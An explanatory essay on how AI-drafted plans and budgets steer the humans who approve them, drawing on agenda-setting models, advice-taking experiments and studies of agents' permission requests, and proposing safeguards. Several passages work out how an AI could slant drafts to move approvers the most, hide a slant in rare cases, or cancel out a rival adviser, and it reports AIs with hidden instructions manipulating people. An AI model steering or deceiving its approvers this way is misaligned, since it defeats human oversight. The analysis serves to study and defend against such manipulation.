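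Suppose an AI drafts a school's repair budget. The head teacher wants to spend $50,000, but if she refuses the draft, the budget stays at last year's $20,000. She considers overspending as bad as underspending by the same amount. She therefore approves a draft of $79,000, because it is $29,000 above what she wants, while refusing would leave her $30,000 below. At $80,000 she is indifferent, and in the model she still approves. This can happen even if she reads every line and chooses correctly between her two options.

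With these preferences, the highest draft she accepts lies as far above her ideal as the fallback lies below it:

highest accepted draft = 50 + (50 − 20) = 80

She would accept up to $100,000 if refusing left her with nothing, but only up to $60,000 if it left her with $40,000. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement voters will approve. For the same reason, they warned that making agencies justify their whole budget from zero could strengthen the agencies, because legislators would rarely let a programme they need drop to nothing. A company could make a similar mistake by requiring approval for every AI plan while leaving its staff no time to plan for themselves, because refusing a plan would then mean the work doesn't get done.

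The $80,000 figure is an upper limit for this illustration because it assumes that the AI knows what the head teacher wants and that she can't simply change the number to 50. Editing a plan whose steps depend on one another is harder than changing one number in a budget. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people's edits made correct plans worse.

An AI can also steer the choice among plans that suit the approver about equally well, even if the fallback isn't bad. The pilots who flew closer to the first storm and those who didn't had all accepted reasonable routes. Writers who accepted only points they agreed with still took their topics from the assistant, which is why Bhat and colleagues compare such tools to "agenda-setting technologies".

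A committee may be easier to steer than one person. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a proposer who makes one proposal after another, each tailored to what the voters have passed so far. The voters foresee this, yet the proposer gets her favourite outcome from any starting point. The result requires a condition on preferences that holds, for example, when a group is dividing a sum of money. The proposer can then win over a different majority each time. A single approver with steady preferences is safer, because she can refuse anything worse than the plan she already has.

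### Adding the pull and the unread drafts

An approver who can edit freely may still stay close to the draft or not read it. Suppose a share *p* of drafts passes unchanged, and the approver edits the rest, giving the draft a weight of *w*. On average, the approved plan then covers this share of the distance from her own plan to the AI's:

p + (1 − p) × w

If *p* is 0.6 and *w* is 0.4, the share is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. In a ward of patients like the one on the drip, 60% would get the drafted 80 millilitres an hour and the other 40% would get 56. The average would be about 70, compared with the 40 the doctors would have ordered without the draft. These values are illustrations, not estimates for any hospital.

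The share of drafts approved without edits in a software log would probably be too high a value for *p*. People are more likely to leave a draft alone when it is close to what they would have written, and those approvals move the outcome very little.

The evidence for *w* is better. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. Each then saw a complete allocation written by an AI and could revise their own. A cash bonus depended on how the final portfolio did in a simulation. The average weight on the AI's plan was 0.41, or 0.51 among the 81% who revised their allocation.

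The experiment also measured leverage directly by showing half of the participants a risky plan from GPT-4 Turbo and the other half a cautious one from GPT-4o, both based on the same table of products. About 37% of the difference between the plans appeared in people's final portfolios. Although neither plan contained an error for a careful reader to catch, those who saw the risky plan put 13.7 percentage points more of their balance into high-risk products, with no detectable gain in return relative to risk. Adding a short explanation of the plan made no clear difference.

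Some of the people who resisted the AI's plan misjudged how it compared with their own. After the task, 27% of participants said that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3% of the original portfolios did. Participants who were wrong about this moved less towards the AI's plan, though some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

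For *p*, the evidence on agents mostly concerns single actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants decided whether to allow actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. Those who decided on every such action approved 40% of them. Another group had written permission rules beforehand, saw only the actions their rules referred back to them, and approved 67% of those.

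*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, users had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user could not have made an informed decision.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some products now ask users to approve a whole plan once instead of approving each step. Users probably pay more attention to each request this way, as the high rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests. But a user who approves a plan without reading it approves every step in it.

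### How far a draft can lean

If an approver gave every draft the same weight, even a low one, an AI that knew the weight could get any result by exaggerating. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* derives this for an adviser with a target of its own. To move the doctor from 40 to 60 when she gives its figure a weight of 0.4, the AI would have to propose 90, because 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 90 = 60.

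In practice, the doctor might throw out a draft of 90. Suppose the chance of acceptance falls steadily with the draft's distance *d* from the approver's own plan, as 1 − d/10, and that she goes back to her own plan whenever she rejects the draft. The average move is then:

d × (1 − d/10)

| Distance of the draft | Chance of acceptance | Average move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
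| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

The average move peaks at 2.5, when the draft is 5 away. On this curve, a moderate slant produces a larger average move than an extreme one. The curve is an illustration, since nobody has measured how acceptance of plans falls with distance.

The result also assumes that the approver rejects outright any draft she doesn't accept. If she instead edits those drafts and gives them a weight of 0.4, the best distance for the AI rises to about 8.3 and the average move to about 4.2. With a weight of 0.5 or more, the most extreme draft on the scale moves her furthest.

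Experiments with numbers fit the editing version better. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, ran six experiments in which people estimated quantities such as distances and calories, then received advice that differed from their estimates by varying amounts. People gave less weight to advice that was very close to their estimate and, less consistently, to advice that was very far from it. But they shifted their estimates more as the advice got farther away, even when it differed from their estimate by 150%. In the sixth experiment, the share of advice that people ignored completely levelled off at 30% to 40% for distant advice, whereas the curve above rises to 100%. *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking* also found larger shifts for more distant advice.

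In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants judged an AI's ranking as less right the further it was from their own, although the correlation was weak (r = −0.23). A moderate slant is therefore probably more effective than a strong one when people can only accept or reject a plan. When they can edit it, a stronger slant may work better, at least until it makes them suspicious of the AI's motives.

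### Trust that the AI has earned

Relying on an AI can be entirely reasonable and still give it leverage. If the AI's typical error is half the doctor's, the best weight on its figure is 0.8, provided that it isn't biased high or low. If a flaw then adds 10 millilitres an hour to every draft, a doctor using that weight passes on 8 of them to the patient. A doctor who unreasonably distrusted the AI and gave its figure a weight of 0.4 would pass on only 4, though her own random errors would reduce accuracy more.

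A hospital could discover a constant slant by comparing many drafts with the orders doctors write unaided. A slant that appears only in rare cases is harder to find. An AI might draft 999 routine plans well and slant the one in which its developer has a financial interest. The approver couldn't tell from the 999 good plans that this one was slanted, and after seeing them she would have a sensible reason to read it quickly.

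A study that finds people rely on an AI sensibly shows only that they do well on cases like the ones it tested, not that they would be safe with an AI that was biased in other cases. Leverage is not harmful in itself, because people should move towards a draft that is better than their own plan. But a rare bad draft can do more damage when the AI's drafts are usually good, because people have more reason to follow it.

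*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permission requests, reports that approval can also become routine without trust, through habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving. An employer can reduce fatigue by cutting the number of requests, but that doesn't address routine approval that comes from well-earned trust.

### Training and running AI on human approval

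This leverage matters for proposals to control AI through human approval. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described "approval-directed agents", which would take the action they expect a human overseer would rate most highly after considering it at length, rather than pursue goals of their own. Christiano argues that this would fail more gently than giving an AI the wrong goal, because an agent with an apathetic overseer who rated actions superficially would do half-hearted work, and someone would soon notice.

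In its ideal form, the proposal avoids much of the leverage described here. The agent compares all the actions open to it, so the overseer isn't limited to a short list. The rating is also the one he would give after hours of thought, rather than a quick judgment made between other tasks.

In a working system, some process must narrow the possible plans to a few candidates, which limits the plans that can be chosen. Developers also have to learn what people approve of from ratings people have actually given, often in a hurry and with the AI's draft in front of them. If the draft influences the rating, the agent learns what people approve of after reading its draft, which may not be what they would have wanted without it.

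Training on approval discourages a slant that people can see. On the illustrative curve, an AI rewarded only for acceptance would do best at a distance of zero, by proposing exactly what the approver would have written. But this training doesn't penalize a slant that approvers miss, so one the AI picked up elsewhere in training could survive.

Christiano recognises the related danger that an agent searching for high ratings could find an action the overseer rates highly because he doesn't understand it. Christiano proposes making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too, so that it would not look for such mistakes. This requires good judgments about many small steps. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands suggests that when people approve an agent's small steps today, they pay less attention as a session goes on.

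Approval also matters for AI systems that are already trained. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by the user's role. At the fourth level, the user is an "approver", and the agent consults them only when it fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission. The paper lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question for this level.

### Refusing, planning first and asking for rivals

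Human approval still gives real protection because the approver can say no, so the head teacher never ends up worse off than with last year's budget. How much this helps depends on how good the fallback is and whether the AI abides by the refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several of an agent's requests, then saw it try another approach and couldn't tell whether it still stayed within the limit they had tried to set.

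The approver can improve her fallback by writing a plan first. If the head teacher has her own $50,000 budget ready, refusing the draft gives her what she wants, and the AI can't get a higher budget past her. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer gains nothing once the fallback reaches the voters' ideal. Writing a plan first does less to keep the draft from shifting her judgment. Everyone in the pension experiment had chosen a portfolio before seeing the AI's, and they still gave it a weight of 0.41.

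Setting terms for a plan is quicker than writing one. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical paper, recommends that people state their purposes and priorities before an agent acts, along with the conditions under which it must hand the decision back. It adds that stating these terms counts as oversight only if some mechanism makes the agent respond to them.

Good terms are also hard to write. In the permission experiment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on each action as it came up (95% confidence interval 10 to 40). That comparison covers the first 94 participants, only 16 of whom wrote rules. Rules for single actions may be harder to get right than a statement of what a plan should achieve.

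Rival drafts give the approver more to choose from. If one AI proposes $80,000 and another $45,000, the head teacher takes the second, and an AI that favours high spending has to propose something closer to $50,000 to be chosen. This works only if the rivals favour different levels of spending, because two copies of a model that favours high spending might both propose $80,000.

An AI that can predict its rival may also be able to cancel out the rival's influence. The model in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* allows an adviser to do this completely if it knows that the person will consult the rival. In the paper's experiment, 69 people made forecasts with advice labelled as coming from two AIs. Their final forecasts gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first estimate, 0.37 to one AI and 0.28 to the other. With these weights, an AI would have to propose about 94 to get the doctor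 to order 60 if her first estimate and the rival's proposal were both 40.

The AI may be unable to tell whether the doctor will also consult the rival. If she doesn't, and gives the draft the weight of 0.65 that participants gave the first AI when it advised alone, a proposal of 94 takes her to 75. The AI then overshoots its target, and the patient gets even more fluid. Occasionally consulting a rival therefore protects the patient mainly if such an extreme draft makes the doctor suspicious, or if the AI proposes a less extreme figure to avoid that suspicion.

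### From the experiments to an AI that plans

Planted errors are a poor model of an AI with its own aim, because experimenters choose the errors in advance, while such an AI could pick the slant a particular approver is most likely to miss. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to this case in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI and then rated them again.

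Some of the AIs had a hidden instruction to promote a harmful option. After talking to one of these, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial decisions, compared with 28% or 36% after talking to a neutral AI (the paper gives both figures). In the personal decisions, the rates were about 42% and 13%. The AIs that were also given a set of psychological tactics were no more effective. Most participants still found the manipulative AIs helpful.

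This suggests that studies with planted errors may underestimate what a strategic AI could do. But the participants were in a conversation, which gives an AI more chances to persuade than a single draft does, and their choices had no real consequences. The researchers fixed the four options, so the AI could not decide what the options were.

Few studies let people choose among several plans that an AI wrote. Research on the mission-planning software with a backup plan comes close, but it predates language models. In the pension experiment, each person saw only one of the two AI plans. An experiment could show one group a risky and a moderate plan, and another group a cautious and a moderate one. If the first group chose riskier portfolios, that would show that an AI could steer people even while giving them a choice.

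Most of the experimental tasks took minutes, while a real plan may run for weeks and go through several approvers. More time gives people more chances to notice a problem, but it can also make the plan harder to reject, because much of the work may already depend on it.

Hardly any experiments follow the same approver through a series of plans that build on one another. Suppose each plan she approves becomes her new starting point, and the AI always proposes a further move of 2. On the illustrative curve, each draft moves her by 1.6 on average, so five drafts move her by 8. A single draft 8 away would have moved her by only 1.6. Vicente and Matute's participants kept making the AI's errors after it was gone, which suggests that people's starting points can shift in this way. With plans, an approver might instead notice the drift and return to her original starting point. Researchers could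 test this by occasionally asking approvers to write a plan without the AI and checking whether those plans drift too.
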